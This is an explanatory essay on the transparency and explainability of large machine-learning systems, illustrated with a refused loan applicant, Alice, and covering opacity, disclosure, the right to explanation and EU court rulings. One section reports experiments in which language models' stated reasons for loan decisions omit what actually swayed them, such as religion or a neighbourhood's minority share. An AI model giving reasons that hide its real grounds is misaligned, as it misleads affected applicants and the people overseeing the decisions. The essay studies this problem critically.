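# Transparency and Explainability of Large Machine-Learning Systems: What Can Be Disclosed

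## What a large learned system is and who asks about it

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules written out by programmers. An automatic procedure adjusts numbers inside the program until its outputs fit a large collection of examples. Such systems now help decide who gets a job, a loan or parole, and the largest produce text, software and images on request. Their makers can describe the adjustment procedure exactly, but they can rarely explain in full why a system produced a particular output.

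Demands for transparency and explainability respond to that gap. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, counts transparency among the most common principles in the AI ethics frameworks issued by companies, governments and civil society groups. There is less agreement about what the principle requires anyone to do, which depends on what the system is, what information there is about it, and who wants to know.

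### How training turns data into weights

Most large learned systems are neural networks, which pass data through many layers of simple calculating units. A weight is a number that sets how strongly one unit acts on another. Together, the weights determine what the model does, and training is the search for good ones.

Take a language model, whose basic task is to predict the next token, a unit of text about three quarters of an English word long. Training begins from more or less arbitrary weights. The procedure feeds in a stretch of text, and the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which in a recent model may hold some 250,000 of them. The procedure then looks up the token that really came next and turns the model's error into a single number, the loss. The usual formula is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the right token. Calculus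 supplies the slope of the loss for each weight, that is, how the loss would respond to a small change in it, and every weight moves a little downhill:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss for that weight

If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.30. When later adjustments raise that probability to 0.2, the loss falls to 1.61. A credit model can learn in the same way from past loans instead of text. Its loss measures how far the predicted chance of repayment was from the actual outcome.

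The procedure repeats this step an enormous number of times, and nobody chooses the individual weights. Each example changes many weights slightly and later examples change them again, so the finished model contains no record of which examples influenced a given weight.

Developers train large language models in stages, and the training set consists of the data from all the stages. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives an unusually full account of this process. The team first trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and writing in many languages. It then used another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, with more long documents and worked reasoning. Next, it trained separate copies of the model on tasks such as web search and scientific reasoning,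 with a program scoring each attempt, and merged the copies into one. A last round of training on demonstrations filled the remaining gaps. About 10 trillion tokens of the team's first-stage material were synthetic, meaning generated by software. A full account of what the model learned from therefore has to cover the programs that generated data as well as the websites that supplied it.

### How large the systems are

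That K2 model has about 375 billion weights. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reports that its V4-Pro model has 1.6 trillion weights and was trained on more than 32 trillion tokens of text. The K3 model in the Kimi line, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights (Kimi, 2026). When developers keep a model's weights private, outsiders have to infer even the number of weights. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) uses how much well-known text a model has memorised to estimate its minimum size, which is above 400 billion weights for the main Google and Anthropic models. The true figures could be much higher.

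Training sets are harder to picture. Four of the K2 models were trained on the same 22 trillion tokens, or roughly 16 trillion words. A person reading 250 words a minute without sleeping would need about 125,000 years to finish them. Image sets have grown too. MNIST, a standard research collection from 1999, holds 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits, which one person could look through. LAION-5B, from 2022, holds more than 5 billion captioned pictures, which its makers extracted from a crawl of the web. GenLaw, a research project on law and generative AI, points out that the creators of a data set that large cannot know the content, source and context of each item. They pick whole sources and run automatic filters, often without testing how each choice affects the model. The developer could therefore answer some questions about training data only by doing further research.

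### One refusal, three lenders

*AI Governance Roundtable #2* (Chen, 2024), the record of a discussion held in Singapore, describes an applicant named Alice who gives a bank all the information it asks for and is rejected without explanation. How much the bank could tell her depends on how it reached the decision.

Suppose first that the bank uses a scorecard that its credit officers wrote by hand. The card gives points for five factors, and the bank refuses anyone whose total is below 100. With invented figures, Alice's card might look like this:

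| Factor | Alice's points | Average of applicants who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 30 | 32 | −2 |
| Debt as a share of income | 8 | 24 | −16 |
| Years in present job | 12 | 15 | −3 |
| Length of credit history | 7 | 18 | −11 |
| Length of residence | 14 | 12 | +2 |
| Total | 71 | 101 | −30 |

US law requires a lender to state its principal reasons for a refusal. *Comment for 1002.9*, the official guidance of the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), describes a way to find them. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, then names the factors with the largest shortfalls. For Alice, these are her debt and the length of her credit history. The letter need not tell her how or why a factor counted against her, and the CFPB doubts that more than four reasons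 would help an applicant. But it requires the reasons to be the real ones. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) connects this requirement with the law's purpose of discouraging discrimination, because a lender free to name any innocuous factor could hide a forbidden one.

The bank could easily go further than the law requires and give Alice the whole card. She could then check the addition, see that she fell 29 points short, and work out which changes would have given her a passing score. She could also confirm that the card has no entry for her religion, and ask the officer who set the points why debt counts so heavily.

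The bank could replace the card with a model learned from past loans. Upstart, a US lending company, uses such a model. According to its *2025 Annual Report*, the training data passed 100 million repayment events at the end of 2025, and a recent update added many people who had never borrowed through the company.

Comparing points works only if the model produces points, and a model of this sort may not. It may take in hundreds of inputs and combine them so that the effect of each depends on the values of the others. A debt of 40% of income might count heavily against a borrower with a short credit history and not at all against one with a long history. So there is no single answer to how much Alice's debt counted against her until someone decides which other borrower to compare her with. There is also no officer to ask about the weight given to debt, because the model learned it from other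 people's repayment records.

The bank can still print every weight and every step of the arithmetic that led to Alice's score. That printout would be complete and true, but as Chen observes, sending someone all of a model's parameters does not help them. A model learned from data can be as readable as the card if it only adds up five inputs. Models become hard to understand when they have many inputs that interact in many ways, but lenders hope those same inputs and interactions will improve the predictions.

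In the last version of the story, the bank gives a language model Alice's whole file, including her forms, bank statements and letters, and asks for a decision with reasons. Alice receives a fluent paragraph about her own circumstances. That paragraph is also an output of the model, and it can leave out what influenced the decision, even though this lender appears to be the most forthcoming of all.

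Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested this on 2,500 synthetic loan applications, comparing decisions on pairs of files that differed in one attribute. In one pair, adding a sentence about the applicant's religion reversed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The model's written reasoning never mentioned religion. It described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one file and as a weakness outweighed by good credit in the other. Across all the applications, the model approved people with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, and its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. The effect is small, and here it favoured the minority. For Alice, the size of the effect matters less than the omission, because neither letter would have given a reader any hint that religion affected the decision.

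Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, tested four small language models on real mortgage applications from five US states. Each model saw every application twice, with identical finances and only the neighbourhood description changed. The two neighbourhoods had closely matched relative incomes but different shares of minority residents. Three of the four models refused the version from the minority neighbourhood significantly more often. The widest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where one model refused 54.7% of applications, compared with 34.0% of the matched versions. The fourth model showed almost no gap in its decisions, but when it refused both versions of an application, it too tended to list more reasons for the one from the minority neighbourhood, which would leave that applicant with more to fix before reapplying.

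Neither experiment studied a working lender. The models in the mortgage study had only seven or eight billion weights, and the researchers put the minority share directly into the prompt, which a careful bank would not do. Even so, the results show that a sensible-looking list of reasons from a language model is weak evidence of how it reached its decision. With the scorecard, the reasons and the decision come from the same five numbers, so Alice can check one against the other.

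### Transparency, disclosure, explanation, interpretability

Transparency means that people outside a system can get information about it. Disclosure is giving that information to the public, a regulator or an individual. An explanation is an account of why the system produced a given output, tailored to the person receiving it. Interpretability is a property of the model itself, the degree to which a person can follow how its inputs lead to its outputs.

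Mittelstadt notes that the field has no agreed definitions of these terms. He keeps "transparency" for information about how people design, test and govern a system, as distinct from how it works inside. Chen adds that some writers treat explainability as a part of transparency. These distinctions matter in Alice's case. The bank that prints out its weights has disclosed a great deal without explaining anything. The bank with the language model has offered something in the form of an explanation, but Alice still does not understand the system. The scorecard is interpretable even if the bank keeps it secret. A system that matters to someone is opaque to them if they lack knowledge of it, and opacity can have more than one cause.

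### What there is to disclose

A developer or a lender could in principle hand over six sorts of thing:

- the training data, or a description of it
- the code that prepared the data and ran the training
- the weights
- records of the training, such as logs and saved intermediate versions of the model
- the results of tests, for accuracy, safety or bias
- the reasons for one output

*K2-Horizon* shows how much a willing developer can disclose. For its six models, the team published the final weights, 380 versions saved during training, the logs of 58 training runs, 21.6 terabytes of training data, 17 collections of code and its test results. For some later stages, it released the programs that regenerate the data. The release doesn't include the reasons for individual outputs, and no release could include them in advance, because someone has to work them out for each case. A researcher can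 use the released material to look for those reasons, but it does little to help Alice.

Few developers come near this. Many publish only the weights. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* reports, for example, that DeepSeek's paper on its V4 models names no specific data sets. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a yearly grading of AI companies by a team that includes Stanford University researchers, found that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training data and computing power were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the index, which added new questions and companies in 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, similarly finds that a few developers are highly transparent, but that the public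 and policymakers know little about how most of the advanced models are developed.

### Who asks, and for what

Alice is an affected person, someone whose case is decided partly on the basis of a system's output. She may want to understand the refusal, contest it, or get a different answer next time, and each requires different information. To contest it, she needs to know whether the bank had her facts wrong or used a factor it should not have. To get a different answer, she needs to know what she can change, so a true reason such as the length of her credit history may be of little use to her this year.

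A regulator wants to know whether the lender or developer complies with the law, including on privacy, copyright and discrimination. The answer depends mostly on patterns across many people, and the reasons for a single decision seldom settle it. Access to the system can therefore matter more to a regulator than an explanation. Agarwal and colleagues found their disparities by running the models 267,936 times and comparing the answers, without needing to examine the models' internals.

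Rightsholders, such as novelists, photographers and newspapers, ask something narrower: did this work go into the training set? They have grounds to ask, since GenLaw records that generative models have reproduced text from copyrighted books and images with trademarks. Neither the weights nor a reason for some output answers the question directly. A list of the training data would, and what providers must publish in the European Union is a summary. (A provider, in the language of the EU's AI Act, is the company or body that places a model on the market.)

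Researchers want enough material to repeat and vary what the developer did. The four K2 models trained on the same text let them compare models of different sizes without differences in training data affecting the result. Outside researchers cannot run that comparison on models whose developers publish neither weights nor data.

The business customer is a firm that builds someone else's model into its own service. Chen says it needs details of the data and the model, known risks and limits, terms of use, and a way to report problems. Often the customer is a bank like Alice's. Agarwal and colleagues cite a survey in which 38% of mortgage lenders used AI in 2024, and 63% of those relied on products from other companies. Such a bank owes Alice its reasons for refusing her, and it has to ask its supplier for some of them.

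## Why these systems are opaque, and in which senses

A bank that asks its supplier why a model refused Alice may not get an answer it can use. The supplier may know the reason but decline to share it, it may send a technical file that nobody at the bank can understand, or its own engineers may not know. In a 2016 paper that much later work builds on, Jenna Burrell distinguished these three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or governments, a lack of technical skill in the audience, and a mismatch between how machine learning works and how people reason.

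These kinds of opacity call for different remedies. If the bank is hiding its scorecard, it can quickly fix the problem by showing the card to Alice, though companies have reasons for keeping trade secrets. If Alice lacks the skill to understand her file, she can be taught, or an expert can read it for her. Teaching would mean that Alice has to study statistics to find out why she has no loan. Larsson, Haresamudram and colleagues (2023) warn in *Four Facets of AI Transparency* that a policy of teaching the public about AI can push the work of scrutinising companies onto individuals.

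The mismatch would remain even if the bank hid nothing and Alice were a statistician. A model with 300 inputs treats an applicant as a point in a space of 300 dimensions, one for each input. Training looks for the weights that best separate good borrowers from bad ones, whether or not a person could put the resulting pattern into words. The five factors on the scorecard form only 10 pairs, while 300 inputs form 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million triples, any of which a learned model can use. People can hold only a few factors in mind at once, which is why Mittelstadt thinks a person can grasp a whole model only if it is fairly simple.

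### Opaque to whom

Burrell lists causes of opacity. The usual starting point for defining opacity itself is *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009), a paper about simulations in science. Under its definition, a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know every element of the process that is relevant to knowledge. The process is essentially epistemically opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know all of those elements.

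A secret scorecard is opaque to Alice only until she sees it, and it isn't opaque to the credit officer who wrote it. The model trained on past loans looks essentially opaque to everyone at the bank, since nobody could examine and justify every step of the computation. But much depends on which elements count as relevant, so the same model can be essentially opaque for one question and quite clear for another. Humphreys notes that one mathematician may need a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to mention. If Alice wants to know whether the bank had her income right, a clerk can look up the few relevant elements. An engineer who wants to know why the model treats short credit histories as it does may need more than anyone can take in.

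This is one reason to agree with San Pedro's *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees. Greif observes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that people use "opacity" sometimes for a property of the system and sometimes for the situation of the person facing it. Humphreys's definition needs both, because it defines what makes a process opaque to someone.

"Essential" opacity may also be less permanent than the word suggests. Humphreys accepts that the opacity would disappear if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that scientists now solve by brute computation, even though human nature would not have changed. Better methods might also remove the opacity of learned models, and research on their internal workings is based on that hope.

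### The rule, the code and the run

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), Creel distinguishes three forms of transparency that even a competent person with full access to a system may lack. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the rule by which the system turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that rule. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular run, including the data and hardware used.

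| Form | Hand-written scorecard | Model learned from past loans |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Add five scores and refuse anyone below 100 | Engineers know the training procedure, but not the rule it produced in any form they can state |
| Structural | A few lines of code that a programmer can check | Engineers can read every weight, but not say what each contributes to the result |
| Run | Alice's five entries and the date | Alice's hundreds of inputs, the version of the model, and the software and machine that ran it |

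A person can have one form without the others. Alice may know the scorecard's rule but not know that the bank's software treats a blank field as zero points. Or she may spot someone else's missed payment in the record of her case without knowing the rule.

Creel's scientific examples show that errors can go unnoticed because of each kind of ignorance. Cosmologists found coding mistakes in two standard software packages only when they compared the results of running the same model on both. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of telescopes carried by balloons, and reading the code would not reveal this. Creel also discusses scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. If police arrest members of one racial group more often for the same conduct, a score based on past arrests carries that bias into sentencing. Finding the bias requires knowing how the data came about.

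Hand-written software can be functionally opaque too. Climate models grow over decades, and programmers patch them with local fixes that have no basis in theory, until nobody can say exactly which algorithm the whole program follows. A neural network's units are simple and its arithmetic can be inspected, but in Creel's view it is still functionally opaque because people do not know how the learned procedure produces its results.

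### Would publishing everything be enough?

A natural response to secrecy is to demand that developers publish everything. The case for thinking that this would settle the matter runs as follows:

1. Everything about a model can be published.
2. Whoever has everything can check any fact about the model.
3. Whoever can check the facts understands the model's decisions.
4. So publication is enough.

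The K2 release, which includes weights, code, logs and training data, suggests that nearly everything about a model can be published. But it covers only a model, and Alice deals with a service that a bank has built on one, with its own instructions and updates. Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, point out that even a full release of code and data gives only a snapshot of a system that keeps changing. Still, no technical obstacle prevents the bank from publishing its additions with dates and version numbers, and giving Alice her own file.

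Full access also lets people check a great deal. Anyone can search the K2 data for a particular sentence, and anyone with enough computing power can run a case again. Facts about a dataset as a whole are harder to check. ImageNet, a research collection of 14 million labelled pictures, included racist and homophobic labels on photographs of real people. Thousands of researchers used it for years before a targeted study drew attention to the problem. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, calculates that fifty people spending 30 seconds on each picture, eight hours a day, would need nearly 300 days to check the labels. A thousand people would need almost four years to read the training text of GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

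Facts about a model's behaviour can also be hard to check. Whether a model ever refuses someone because of religion depends on how it would treat every possible applicant. With 100 yes-or-no inputs, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible applicants, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer testing a billion of them each second would need about 40 trillion years. Testing a sample provides evidence but cannot cover every case. The scorecard is easier to check because its points add up, so reading the entries for its five factors settles the question for everybody. For large models, even where full access would in principle allow someone to check any fact, some facts cannot be checked in practice.

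The weakest step in the argument is the one from checking to understanding. A very small network, a single unit called a perceptron, illustrates the problem. It adds up its weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. A lender might count high debt as 1 and a short credit history as 1, give each a weight of 1, and refuse anyone whose total exceeds 1.5. Alice has both, so her total is 2 and the lender refuses her. If she had only one of them, her total would be 1 and she would pass, so each made the whole difference to the outcome. The arithmetic is complete and correct, but it does not divide the responsibility between them. A reader can understand the refusal from a simple rule, which is that this lender refuses people who have both problems.

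A person reading one weight a second would take nearly 12,000 years to read the largest K2 model, and would still not have a rule of that kind. In an earlier book, Humphreys suggested that a computation would become transparent if someone could slow it down enough to examine each step. Creel replies that examining a long program this way could take longer than a human lifetime, and that even a completed examination might not show how the steps interact or how much each contributed. Humphreys himself quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who describes a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water and produces a mountain of tape in which nobody could recognise turbulence or temperature.

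Ananny and Crawford recall that Google's photo software labelled Black people as gorillas, and that engineers with total access to such systems could not say precisely where the fault lay. They argue that seeing inside a system is different from understanding it, and that people often learn more by interacting with a system and watching how it responds. They also doubt that exposure brings accountability when those exposed are powerful enough to ignore it. Even if Alice understood perfectly why she was refused, she would need someone with the authority to reverse the decision.

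Publication is still useful, although the argument that access is sufficient goes too far. The critics of ImageNet could do their work because they had access to the data, and few of the people in the photographs could have done that work themselves.

### Showing and telling

Some scholars of European law worry about the opposite mistake. As lawmakers and researchers accepted that disclosure does not produce understanding, they began to use "transparency" to mean explanation. In older laws on public access to documents, the word meant that outsiders could see the minutes or the data and judge for themselves. Under the newer usage, the holder of the information writes an account of it, choosing what to include, and can keep the original private.

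These scholars made the complaint about the EU's AI Act while it was still a draft. The draft required providers of high-risk systems, such as those for credit scoring, to give their business customers instructions covering the system's accuracy, its limits and how to interpret its outputs. A provider could write these instructions without showing anyone the model's internals.

The complaint is persuasive in Alice's case. An applicant who received only the language model's paragraph about debt could not have discovered that religion had affected the decision. Researchers discovered it by running the model on paired files. Such access is far less than full publication, but it lets outsiders test what a lender tells people. A lender that offers explanations in place of disclosure is asking people to trust those explanations without being able to check them.

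### The comparison with human lenders

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, doubt that Alice would have learned more from a human credit officer. They cite a researcher's remark that much human decision-making depends on the first few seconds and on how much the decision-maker likes the applicant, so a well-dressed person has a better chance of a loan than a dishevelled one. People are often wrong about their own motives and make up reasons afterwards. Nobody asks a credit officer to describe the brain processes behind a refusal, so Zerilli and colleagues consider it a double standard to ask for the equivalent from a machine.

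Their proposal draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of explaining behaviour. The physical stance explains it by matter and its laws, the design stance by how the parts of a thing work together, and the intentional stance by beliefs and desires. An intentional explanation might be that the officer refused Alice because he believed that she owed too much and wanted to avoid a loss. People ordinarily justify actions this way. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation of automated decisions, but they think the explanation should be of this everyday kind and need not describe the machinery. In 2018, a committee of the UK House of Lords called it unacceptable to deploy a system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it could give a full and satisfactory explanation. Zerilli and colleagues fear that such a rule could keep neural networks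 out of medicine, law and finance, where the networks might do the most good.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill opposes an argument with two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and the second is that, if so, the concern that it should be more transparent is mistaken. The second premise is weak, because if credit officers' and models' decisions are both poorly explained, applicants may have a good complaint against both. But the comparison does expose a common illusion. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports the view of Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues that people object more to opaque algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

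Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard of transparency. Their main example is Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max that crashed, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor gave the wrong angle for the aircraft, and the automatic stability system pushed its nose down. One could say that the system "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. That account is accurate enough, but it doesn't help prevent another crash. Investigators needed to know that the design relied heavily on one sensor.

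Günther and Kasirzadeh grant that human faults may also call for design explanations, but neuroscience can seldom supply them. Engineers can usually say more about an algorithm's design than anyone can about a brain's, and they can change the algorithm more easily. This control brings responsibility, and so a default duty to make algorithms as transparent as is feasible at reasonable cost. The duty can be overridden, for instance when it would prevent a powerful but opaque model from achieving a breakthrough. Günther and Kasirzadeh also mention that people, unlike machines, have a right to privacy, which may protect a credit officer's mind from inspection.

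The two sides are therefore closer than their titles suggest. Much of their disagreement is about what an explanation is for. Everyday reasons may be enough to justify a decision to the person affected, while finding a fault often requires knowledge of the design. Alice may want both a justification and a way to find faults.

Everyday reasons must also help to predict behaviour. Günther and Kasirzadeh stress that Dennett allows people to attribute a belief to a system only on that condition. In the loan experiment with paired files, the everyday explanation fails this test. If the model had "believed" that a certain debt ratio was an insurmountable problem, it should have refused both applicants with that ratio, but it approved one. A human officer's reasons might fail too, but this is hard to check because an officer who sees the same file twice may remember it. Researchers can put thousands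 of altered files through a model and compare the answers, which is a practical reason to expect more of the model.

### Whether explanation can keep up

Models have kept growing, while the letter to Alice has stayed about a page long. Sarkar argues from this that explanation may never catch up with complexity. An explanation compresses what happened inside a model, and its length is limited because studies of users have found that too much information defeats its purpose. As the number of weights rises, an explanation of the same form must leave out more and becomes a less faithful description of the computation.

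The conclusion is less certain than the arithmetic. The number of weights measures the model's size, but an explanation has to summarise only the behaviour someone asks about. If a model with a trillion weights refused everyone who had missed a payment last month, one sentence would fully explain the refusals. People explain their own actions this way too. In one of Sarkar's own examples, an employee arrives late because the bus was cancelled, and everyone accepts that explanation without needing to know what happened in the employee's brain. The difficulty with large models is that nobody knows in advance which of their decisions can be explained so briefly.

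Sarkar also argues that a method often doesn't need a correct explanation to be useful. Astronomers accurately predicted the movements of the planets for centuries with a theory that put the Earth at the centre. A spelling checker that mishandles technical terms is still useful because the writer can see its mistakes and fix them. Explanations take labour and computing time, and users of film recommendations or search suggestions rarely want them.

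The astronomer and the writer could both compare the output with the world, but neither Alice nor the bank can see whether she would have repaid a loan she never received. Sarkar accepts that explanation is key where errors have serious consequences, but sees that these uses are hard to separate from trivial ones because one general model may serve both. For example, a bank can buy a model that suggests search terms and use it to read loan files.

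## What counts as a meaningful explanation for an affected person

Alice, who was refused a loan, may want to understand the decision, contest it or get a different answer next time. Taylor (2023) argues in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* that, to serve these aims, an explanation of an automated decision should suit the person asking and identify difference makers, the factors without which the decision would have gone the other way. Someone who asks why a friend stole a car wants to hear about motives, while an engineer may want to know how the window broke. A true explanation can help Alice even if it names something she cannot change. If she was refused because of her short credit history, she can look for a lender that gives it less weight. To judge whether the bank treated her fairly, she would also need to know how it applied its criteria to other people. In Taylor's view,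 a single explanation need not serve every aim, but people in general should be able to get explanations that serve each one.

### The case for a moral right

An explanation can be useful to Alice without the bank owing her one. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that institutions often do owe it. Her argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. A duty on decision-makers amounts to a right if it protects a weighty and widespread interest from a real threat, does so better than the alternatives, and comes at a cost that nobody could reasonably reject.
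2. People subject to powerful institutions that they cannot avoid have a weighty interest in "informed self-advocacy".
3. Opaque rules and algorithms threaten that interest.
4. Explanations protect it better than other kinds of information do.
5. Institutions can give suitable explanations at a tolerable cost.
6. So people have a right to explanations from these institutions.

Informed self-advocacy means having a say in the rules, planning one's conduct to meet them, and getting mistakes corrected. An applicant who cannot find out a bank's rules can do little of this. Vredenburgh's argument covers private institutions that control important goods, and it applies to human bureaucracies as well as algorithms. One of her examples is the Washington, D.C., school system, which in 2009 introduced a complex proprietary model to identify weak teachers and used the results to help decide whom to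 fire. The teachers could not find anyone to explain the firings.

To challenge a decision, most people need an explanation as well as evidence that something has gone wrong. Vredenburgh describes Kyle Behm, who had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder and applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013 without getting any of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, on a personality test. That was enough for his father, a retired lawyer, to file a discrimination complaint, but most applicants don't have that kind of help. A woman who learns that she was denied a job because of her credit score probably doesn't know that the employer treated the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful one. She can't challenge the rule unless she knows the employer's reason for it.

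For this purpose, Vredenburgh thinks institutions should describe the relevant rules in general terms and give the main reasons for them, so that people can object. Institutions should also say what tends to cause the outcome people care about, so that they can plan. People do not need the full history of one decision. For Alice, this might mean learning that the bank refuses people who combine high debts with short credit histories, why it does so, and what generally helps borrowers keep up their repayments.

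A general description of how an algorithm worked helped welfare claimants in Australia. The government's algorithm for detecting overpayments spread each person's yearly income evenly across the year, so it credited seasonal workers with income in weeks when they had earned little or nothing. Once campaigners publicised this method, people could correct mistaken debt notices without detailed information about their own cases.

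Simple explanations are cheap but may be too crude to use, while detailed ones are expensive because institutions would have to tailor them to each person. Vredenburgh proposes to combine general rules with experts whom people can consult for free, like the caseworkers who guide people through a welfare system. An expert who sees many cases can also notice patterns that a single applicant could not. If nobody can state the rules of a complex model, computer scientists can sometimes build a simpler model that gives similar outputs and explain that instead. But the simpler model may be inaccurate, and people may then think they understand a decision when they do not. Where the stakes are high and an institution imposes harms or controls something people are entitled to, Vredenburgh would forbid procedures so opaque that people cannot learn how to meet the rules. She would accept looser explanations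 for decisions that distribute benefits.

### Objections to the right

Taylor doubts that anyone can extract the explanations people want from opaque systems, and would judge those systems by their outcomes. Outcomes can show a lot. The mortgage experiment, for example, found higher refusal rates for minority neighbourhoods. But an audit of outcomes is unlikely to reveal that Alice's file contains someone else's missed payment.

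In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that such a right would mostly be superfluous, impossible to satisfy or a worse way of securing the same goods. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but consider these cases too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right. Their argument therefore depends largely on how many errors audits and appeals would catch without explanations. Appeals are unlikely to catch many if people don't know whether they have grounds to appeal.

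An explanation that serves self-advocacy has to be true and open to independent checking. Cordasco and Véliz, writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2026, object that requiring such explanations makes decisions less accurate in fields where decision-makers must discover the right criteria as they go along, whether a person or a machine decides. They conclude that self-advocacy alone cannot support a general right to an explanation, although legality, fairness or trust may still require a full one. Lending only partly fits their description of these fields, because a bank knows it is looking for people who will repay but uses a model to find which facts predict repayment.

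Edwards and Veale argue in *Enslaving the Algorithm* that individual rights in privacy law have long placed an unreasonable burden on ordinary people, who have to do the work of exercising them. They fear that a right to information about algorithms would create only the illusion of a remedy. Free expert help would lighten the burden. Vredenburgh agrees that an explanation cannot overturn a decision without an appeals process in which to use it.

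### The dispute over European law

In 2017, legal scholars disagreed about whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, contained a right to explanation. The regulation took effect the following year. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. In cases of contract or consent, the person can still express a point of view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

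Article 15(1)(h) lets the person ask the controller, the organisation that decides how and why to use the data, for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The controller must also describe the significance and expected consequences of the processing.

Neither article uses the word "explanation". The word appears in recital 71, one of the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret an EU law but are not binding. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining a specific decision. A credit agency can tell Alice in advance what types of data it considers and what lenders do with the score. It can tell her which data counted in her case, and how heavily, only after it has scored her. The three authors concluded that the GDPR guarantees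 only a "right to be informed" about how a system works in general. Because an earlier draft of the law had included a right to have specific decisions explained, they inferred that lawmakers had left it out on purpose.

Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, argued that a right to meaningful information about the logic of a decision is a right to explanation, whatever it is called. Because the right belongs to the affected person, the information must be meaningful to someone without technical training. Their practical test was whether the information lets her do something, at a minimum exercise her legal rights. For example, she should understand the decision well enough to tell whether she has a claim for discrimination. They acknowledged that explanations also matter for a person's autonomy, but thought such a vague interest would carry little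 weight against a concrete one such as trade secrecy. They also opposed a fixed format, because requiring companies always to list the principal factors might exclude neural networks that can be usefully explained in another way.

The word "solely" posed a problem for any such right, because a bank might escape Article 22 by having a clerk approve every refusal without reading it. Selbst and Powles pointed to draft guidelines from European data protection authorities, which said that a token human role would not be enough to avoid it. Another gap appeared when a credit agency calculated a score and a lender made the decision. The agency could say that it had decided nothing, and the lender could say that it did not know how the agency had reached the score. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union addressed this gap in *SCHUFA*, a case about a German credit agency. It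 held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

### The ten-euro phone contract

The Court explained what "meaningful" requires in a case about a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. An Austrian phone company refused the contract to a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as insufficiently creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected it from having to tell her more than it already had. It had told her, among other things, that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight.

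In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that the information the agency had given CK did not let her understand how it had arrived at her score. The ruling became final. The City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce it, decided that the agency had done enough, even though the agency had provided nothing new. CK then challenged that decision in the Administrative Court in Vienna.

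That court appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to disclose to her. The expert said the agency had to give her at least her personal data, the formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. It should also list scores from the six months before and after hers that used the same rule, so that she could check the agency's answer. The court had good reason to want a check, because the information the agency had sent CK indicated very good credit, yet the actual assessment had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

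The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how to interpret the GDPR, and the Court answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. The Court compared translations of "meaningful", some of which suggest usefulness or relevance and others importance or intelligibility, and held that these senses complement each other. It then considered the purpose of the right, reasoning that people cannot effectively contest a decision if they do not understand the reasons for it. Article 15(1)(h) therefore gives them "a genuine right to an explanation", as Selbst and Powles had argued. This right covers both how the mechanism works and the result.

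The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because a person could not readily understand either. The company must still give an explanation when the process is complex. Because the explanation must cover what was "actually" applied, the agency had to explain any difference between its real assessment of CK and the favourable result it had sent her.

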